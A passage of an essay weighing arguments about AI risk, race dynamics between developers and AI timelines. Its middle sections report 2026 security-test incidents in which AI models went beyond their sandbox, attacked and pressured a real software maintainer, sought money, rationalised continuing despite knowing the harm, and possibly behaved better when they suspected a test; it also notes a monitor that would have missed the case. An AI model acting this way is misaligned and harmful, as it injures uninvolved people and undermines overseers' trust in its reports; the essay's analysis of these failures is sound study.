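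Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to crave power as people do. But his premise is the orthogonality thesis, which also implies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to keep people safe. Skeptic accepts that machines will probably lack a lust for power, but adds that they will probably lack empathy and fairness too.

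Omohundro's argument also does not require a lust for power. The strawberry machine had no ancestors to inherit one from. It took the cameras because they raised its score, much as someone who hates driving may buy a car to get to work. Pinker's objection would defeat the argument only if greed had to come from an appetite, but planning is enough to produce it.

His next objection is harder to answer. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and still wreck it through an elementary misunderstanding of its instructions. Such a machine would probably know that nobody wanted every computer on Earth to guard a strawberry. But knowing what people meant won't change what it does unless its goal is to do what they meant. An accountant, similarly, may understand what a tax law is for and still advise a client to follow only its wording.

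### Would a more intelligent machine have better morals?

If Kant's followers are right that a fully rational being is also a moral one, the orthogonality thesis fails for the most intelligent machines, and they would be the safest. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems, had a similar hope for a different reason. He expected intelligent machines to learn that cooperation and diversity bring better results, and thought it might be best to let them develop ethics superior to ours.

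Helbing's reason holds only while cooperation is beneficial. People trade with others of roughly equal strength because they would lose a lot by fighting them. A machine far stronger than everyone else would have less to gain from trade, unless it cared about the other side.

Kant's view doesn't depend on whether acting morally serves one's interests, so it needs a different reply. Followers of David Hume say that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. A con artist may know why fraud is wrong and feel no inclination to stop. Kantians answer that such a person isn't fully rational, which may be true. But a machine could also be extremely good at planning without being rational in Kant's sense, and its skill at planning would be enough to make it dangerous.

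In a related objection, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in a 2022 paper that the usual case for AI risk combines two claims that use different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control requires *general* intelligence, the sort people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could examine a foolish goal and reject it, and nobody has shown that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could escape human control. Müller's own earlier survey used the instrumental notion, describing intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour "conducive to reaching goals".

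Careless versions of the argument do have this gap, but there are two ways to fill it. First, a machine that examines its goal has to judge it by some standard, and if its only standard is its present goal, it will probably approve. Second, a machine may be able to gain a great deal of power through instrumental skill alone. It could excel at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning ahead, which are all ways of reaching a given goal, while being hopeless at moral philosophy. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, but they deny that this would be due to superintelligence.

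### Do trained systems have open-ended goals?

Omohundro and Turner both describe a machine that maximises something. Engineers build language models without writing down a quantity to maximise. They train a network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer. The network learns a lot about what people value from this training, and it may never acquire a goal that extends beyond its current task. For example, it may have no further goal once it has translated a letter.

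The roboticist Joshua Bongard expected a machine's danger to depend on how much leeway people give it in fulfilling its goals. He thought machines that pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would be useful but dull, while machines told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would be fascinating at first but probably dangerous before long. On this view, even very capable machines pose little danger if people give them limited jobs.

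Machines are trained on examples, and several rules can fit the same examples. Skeptic gives the example of a system that has learned to recognise cats from photographs and is then shown a cartoon cat. The photographs don't determine whether the cartoon counts as a cat. Similarly, a machine that earns a reward whenever its trainer is pleased might learn either to please the trainer or to get the reward. Both lead to the same behaviour until the machine can take the reward for itself.

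Language models now recognise cartoon cats easily and have learned far more of what people mean than many early writers on the subject expected, which supports the optimists. It is less clear that this knowledge controls what the models do. A machine with a limited job may also use terrible means to finish it. Both problems came up in the summer of 2026, when AI models attacked real targets during security tests.

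### An attack during a British security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. AI agents in an exercise had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and some had gone outside that network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

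In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real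 person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another program made up the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the team asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, so an honest mistake can't explain its behavior. Most of the other models that the team replayed also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, though for some of them this gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

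The team then added a section to the summary explicitly prohibiting the model from attacking. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs, which is too many, but the prohibition worked in the other 22. Before that, 16 pieces of evidence about a real victim had failed to stop the model.

When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't. In some answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although the year really was 2026. In others, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only one left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on.

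Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is completing the task. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic looked for the cause of similar reasoning in its own records but didn't find a definitive one. Biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training directly rewarded it. More training on good conduct made it rarer.

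### Are newer models safer?

To find out whether the attack was a freak event, AISI's team put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, most of them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
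| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent as OpenAI's models became more capable, and it also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. This may be partly for the same reason that the skilful strawberry machine stole. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't go through with an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back only because it expects to fail will probably attack more often as its skills improve.

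But the rate fell from 60 per cent in Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent in its successor, Mythos 5.1, so greater capability doesn't have to lead to more attacks. How developers train a model seems to matter a great deal.

It is harder to say how much safer the newer Claude models are, because they more often recognised that they might be in a test of their conduct and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to judge, because in 89 per cent of its runs its reasoning correctly identified the results it was getting as fabricated. It might behave differently with a real target.

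The results also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's own simulation of a different incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, far more often than in AISI's exercises. Both sets of tests suggest that Anthropic's newer models attack less, but neither gives a reliable figure for how often they would attack in ordinary work.

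### Harmful means without a lasting drive for power

These cases support one part of Omohundro's argument. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to harm a stranger, and there is no sign that it was hostile to the maintainer. It was trying to finish an exercise, and attacking the maintainer looked like a way to do that.

Another incident included a small search for resources. Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left it on. In one case, Mythos 5 needed an email address, and registering one required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because money is useful for most goals and the model looked for it only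 as a means to its next step.

By contrast, a model with a lasting drive for power might keep collecting money or access after finishing its task, or take things the task didn't require. It might also try to stop people from switching it off, whatever its task was. Anthropic found no evidence in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. The company also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

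Some models also responded to what they learned about their targets. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, although it continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it. Its attack rate fell significantly when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A machine that wanted power for its own sake would have had less reason to care about permission.

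This evidence has limits. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which leaves little time for a long-term plan to become apparent. Hacking was part of the assigned task in every exercise, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. Investigators also rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which can be misleading. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

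The incidents also raise problems for some of the more hopeful arguments. Mythos 5 could state that an attack would hurt a real person and still carry it out, so learning what people value didn't make it act on those values. A Kantian could fairly reply that its reasoning was terrible and that a better reasoner might have stopped. Limiting a machine's resources may be easy in practice, as Dietterich argues, but the testers in Britain deliberately left internet access on, and the people who set up Anthropic's exercises left it on by mistake.

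A machine can do serious harm without a drive for power. If it will use harmful means to finish a limited task, greater capability gives it more such means and makes them more likely to work. The length of the task also matters. Mythos 5 had no further use for money once the exercise was over, but a machine whose job was to make a company grow would have a use for more money every year.

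## Does the greed of the builders make it dangerous?

The people who build AI want money, but greed alone doesn't explain why they would risk a disaster. Those who blame greed often reason that safety work takes time and money, so a greedy company will do too little of it. But a disaster would hurt the company too, so even a greedy one has a reason to prevent it.

The usual explanation is *race dynamics*, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work in order to finish first.

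### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

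A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and thinks it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. They begin with the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth *s* on average, so the team gains about 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

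If both teams start at *s* = 0.8, the gain from cutting precautions is 0.008, which is more than the loss, so both teams cut them. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005, and the race then ends in disaster half the time.

Both teams would have done better with complete safety. Each would then have had an even chance of a success worth 1, or 0.5 on average, and now each can expect only 0.25. But neither can escape alone. A team that goes back up to 0.6 while its rival stays at 0.5 loses the race so often that its average falls to about 0.24. Economists call such a situation, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, a *Nash equilibrium*. For *n* teams it lies at

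*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
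| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that probably won't win has less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

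More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose that two bitter rivals know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker team can score 0.5 by dropping every precaution, so the stronger one is sure of winning only if its own safety is no higher than 0.3. If the gap were 0.05, its safety would have to fall to 0.05. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't react to it in this way.

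These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one finishing line and no customers, courts or second prizes. Nobody knows the real value of *µ* either, but it matters. If *µ* were 2, the two teams that know nothing would take every precaution, since cutting corners would gain them too little.

### A team of saints would race too

The model doesn't depend on why a team wants to win. If every team cared twice as much about every outcome, they would all choose the same safety levels. Those levels depend instead on how much worse each team thinks the world, or its own finances, would be if another team won.

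A charity that wants to cure diseases might believe its rival would use a powerful AI to rule the world. If it values the rival's success only a tenth as much as its own, its enmity is 0.9. If the rival thinks the same of the charity, the two-team race with no knowledge ends in disaster 44 per cent of the time, almost as often as the race between bitter enemies. Two greedy companies that would each get half the other's winnings, because they own each other's shares, would have an enmity of 0.5 and take every precaution. Well-meaning rivals can therefore be more dangerous than greedy companies that share their winnings.

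Governments can distrust each other in the same way even when they expect no profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival country seemed unacceptable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that even teams that know how hard alignment is may move resources away from safety to win.

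Greed does matter when it creates the rivalry, such as when the first company to finish takes the whole market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and considers having them promise in advance to share out any enormous profits. The promise would give two greedy companies less reason to race, but it would have little effect on the charity, which isn't afraid of losing money.

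*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that two rivals can race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, even one that could kill everyone. If the catastrophe would be equally bad for both sides whoever caused it, it cancels out when each side compares going first with going second, leaving only the fear of coming second. This holds however large the catastrophe is, but only if each side thinks its own restraint won't make the catastrophe less likely. In a different model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

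*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Unsafe choices depended on what the opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, not by testing predictions made beforehand, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

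### The money at stake in 2026

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in.

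Anthropic's accounts illustrate this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

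Waiting is expensive for a developer with such bills. If holding back a new model for a month of safety tests cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $570 million, as much as its operating loss for the whole quarter. Rivals add to the pressure. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may be one reason.

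None of this proves that a developer has cut its safety work. Accounts from people who say they have seen it happen are better evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading developers in 2024, some from OpenAI, because they thought release dates were taking priority over safety. They knew the companies from the inside, but they aren't a fair sample of employees, since people who stay in a job tend to criticize it less in public.

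### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this picture of a race is misleading. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect people to remain in control of it. An invention changes the world only as people adopt it, which takes time. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. If hospitals and banks adopt AI as slowly, regulators and insurers will have time to learn what goes wrong.

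On this view, the race to build AI has no single finishing line, and a company with an unsafe product can lose to its rivals. For example, in 2023 a self-driving car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

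*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this kind of punishment in a race model. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a careless team is faster, but customers may find out and abandon it. Suppose that 90 customers are choosing between two companies. If both are careful, each gets 45. A company that becomes twice as fast by being careless gets 60, unless the customers find out, in which case it gets none. If they find out with probability *p*, it can expect

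60 × (1 − *p*)

customers, which is less than 45 once *p* is above 25 per cent. So if the rival stays careful and precautions cost nothing except speed, a one-in-four chance of exposure is enough to make carelessness a bad bargain.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which seems too fast for Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity. They could answer that buying AI is quicker than reorganising work around it, just as a factory could buy an electric motor in an afternoon but took much longer to reorganise. A better objection is that AI can do some harm before it is widely adopted. The AI models that attacked real targets in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, so slow adoption did nothing to prevent the attacks.

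### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Cruise lost its business because everyone could see whose car it was. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer also knows whom to blame and can sue or leave. Developers therefore have good reason to prevent such harm, and greedier ones should try harder to prevent it.

Other harms fall on people who are not the AI companies' customers. If criminals use a free model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and they may never learn which model it was. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked in the British security test was not a customer either. Economists call such a harm an *externality*, and a polluted river is the standard example.

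Even a court that always found the right culprit couldn't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average, that costs the world

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If a company could pay out at most $150 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster would put its average loss at $150 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending $1 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even if the precaution were worth far more than that to the world. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to make the company pay.

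This affects how far we can trust the more reassuring models. In the main version of the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, the careless team bears the whole risk of a setback, and a supplement deals with harm to everyone else. The 2026 experiment also tested only risks to the players themselves. A company that might go bankrupt through its own carelessness has a reason to be careful, but we can't infer from that how careful it will be with strangers' lives.

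### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

Companies sometimes limit harm to strangers even when this makes their products less capable. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material.

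Customers don't punish this kind of harm, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. So the cuts are evidence of restraint, but Moonshot gave up fairly little by making them. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so Moonshot lost about a sixth of the improvement. The released model also came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding, a skill customers pay for. Moonshot may have had other motives too, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned chips.

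A rival can also undo one company's restraint. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another model that anyone can download, scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test, so a criminal could use it instead.

### Promises with dates

An agreement among rivals could prevent this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines.

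The deadlines came in December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as happened in the summer. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

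Audits can help even without a legal penalty if they make exposure more likely, since a company that fears exposure has less to gain from being careless. This works only if the auditors can publish what they find. The six companies also do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which together account for $390 billion of the $828 billion, or any Chinese developer.

### Could rivals agree on a speed limit?

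In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, calling for developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed a way to measure those increases (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

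His measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he explains that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by reward that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. He argues that a limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers to do more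 reinforcement learning. A tax on engine size has the same weakness, because car makers can add a turbocharger to a smaller engine.

Even with a perfect measure, teams would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose the two bitter rivals in the first example both promise complete safety, and one then secretly lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 59.5 per cent, and its average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54, so it gains by cheating unless the other team can detect it.

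When Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, they assume that the teams have no agreement, and they admit in a footnote that secrecy can make one harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. Teams may therefore be safer knowing less if they have no agreement, but they need to be able to check on each other if they have one.

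At present, rivals and the public can't see much and have to take a good deal on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to keep back information that could help other developers, which is reasonable in a race.

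Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and report on its safety practices. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers agree to coordinate their pace. If it is right, some of what it does now is a response to its rivals, as the race model would predict.

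### Fewer builders or more?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging competing AI teams to merge. In their model, a single team with no rivals would take every precaution. But the model gives every success the same value, whether the winner shares the benefits or uses its AI to dominate everyone else.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people a choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI makes money from being allowed to compete, but whether the argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it. Suppose that a safe AI is worth 1 to the public in a competitive market and 0.6 in the hands of one company, and that a disaster is worth 0. A race with a 50 per cent chance of disaster is then worth 0.5, so the monopoly is better. If precautions reduce the risk to 30 per cent, the race is worth 0.7 and competition is better.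 Anyone who thinks that a disaster would be final, but that people could eventually break up a monopoly, should give the monopoly a higher value.

Agreed limits would let AI companies keep competing over price and usefulness without gaining customers by neglecting safety, much as airlines compete without skipping engine inspections. Airlines can't skip these inspections because inspectors can look inside the engine and ground the plane. AI developers have so far promised to hire inspectors, but not to give them comparable access or authority.

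## Does the danger depend on when such systems arrive?

Inspectors need time to learn what to look for, and engineers need time to make AI systems safe. Whether they have enough time depends on how soon far more capable systems arrive, how fast those systems then improve, and whether reliable safety methods exist by then.

The danger depends on when safety work starts and how fast machines improve, so we can learn little from the arrival date alone. Suppose the safety work takes 15 years. Systems that arrive in 2050 will be safe if the work starts in 2030 but dangerous if it starts in 2045. If machines passed human ability in 2030 and improved slowly over the next twenty years, people would have many chances to correct mistakes. They would have hardly any chances if machines passed human ability in 2045 and left people far behind within a month.

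### Is the danger too distant to matter?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Three quarters said at some point in the interview that very general AI would come eventually. Of these, about a third expected it within 50 years, and 40 per cent thought it would take 50 to 200 years.

One computational neuroscientist accepted much of the argument for danger but put the danger far in the future. In *Interview with cvgig*, the transcript of a conversation on 24 March, the researcher "completely" agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and doubted that a society could even agree on what to ask for. But the researcher thought general AI was "50 plus years" away. The researcher said AI was improving exponentially, but that progress that later levels off also grows exponentially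 at first. The researcher wanted strong evidence of the "near advent" of such systems before switching to work on the problem, and until then considered it "something to get to eventually".

This can be a sensible way to divide one's time. An engineer in 1900 could have done little to make jet aircraft safer. But waiting for evidence works only if the evidence comes early enough. If it appears five years before the machines do and the safety work takes 15 years, everyone who waited will finish it ten years after the machines arrive. Four and a half years after that interview, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

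### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

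In a simplified version of that curve, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, on a two-hour task. It has an even chance on an eight-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 32-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

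*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the horizon of the leading models at around 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

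Nobody knows whether either trend will continue, but the two would lead to very different horizons. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold each year, from 27 hours to 270 after one year (nearly seven weeks of full-time work) and 2,700 after two. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 89 hours after one year and 290 after two.

Even specialists struggle to predict the next few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The 27 hours reached in November is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

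### Can we trust the 27 hours?

Long tasks are expensive to time. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if METR's human timings are wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, the true horizons could be 2.3 times higher or lower. On that basis, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

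If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that error, a factor of 2.3, shifts predicted dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

The time-horizon scale also doesn't track difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it appeared, but this doesn't account for the growth since 2025, because difficulty rises fairly steadily on longer tasks.

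A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI models can handle, based on METR's tasks, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work, and 41 times for Google's.

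A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. If progress on real work is as fast as progress on tests, Naam's figures imply only a slight delay in the arrival of very capable systems. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house figure grew much more slowly than test results would suggest, so the delay could become much longer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

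Models also did badly at some tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article adds that the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Such ratings are hard to convert into hours or project forwards.

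### Will progress speed up?

AI that helps improve AI could shorten the time people have to react. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's study of research at Anthropic in October 2026. By this account, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. But METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication could support several interpretations.

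In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to do more research work, that work has to increase the total research effort, and that effort has to produce still better AI. The extra work may not increase the total effort if there are too few chips for testing ideas. The doubling so far is evidence against the view that such a shortage would prevent any speed-up, but the shortage could still appear later.

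### Forecasts that differ by decades

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, sooner than he had predicted before. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by AGI Hassabis means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026).

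An outside panel was far more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events.

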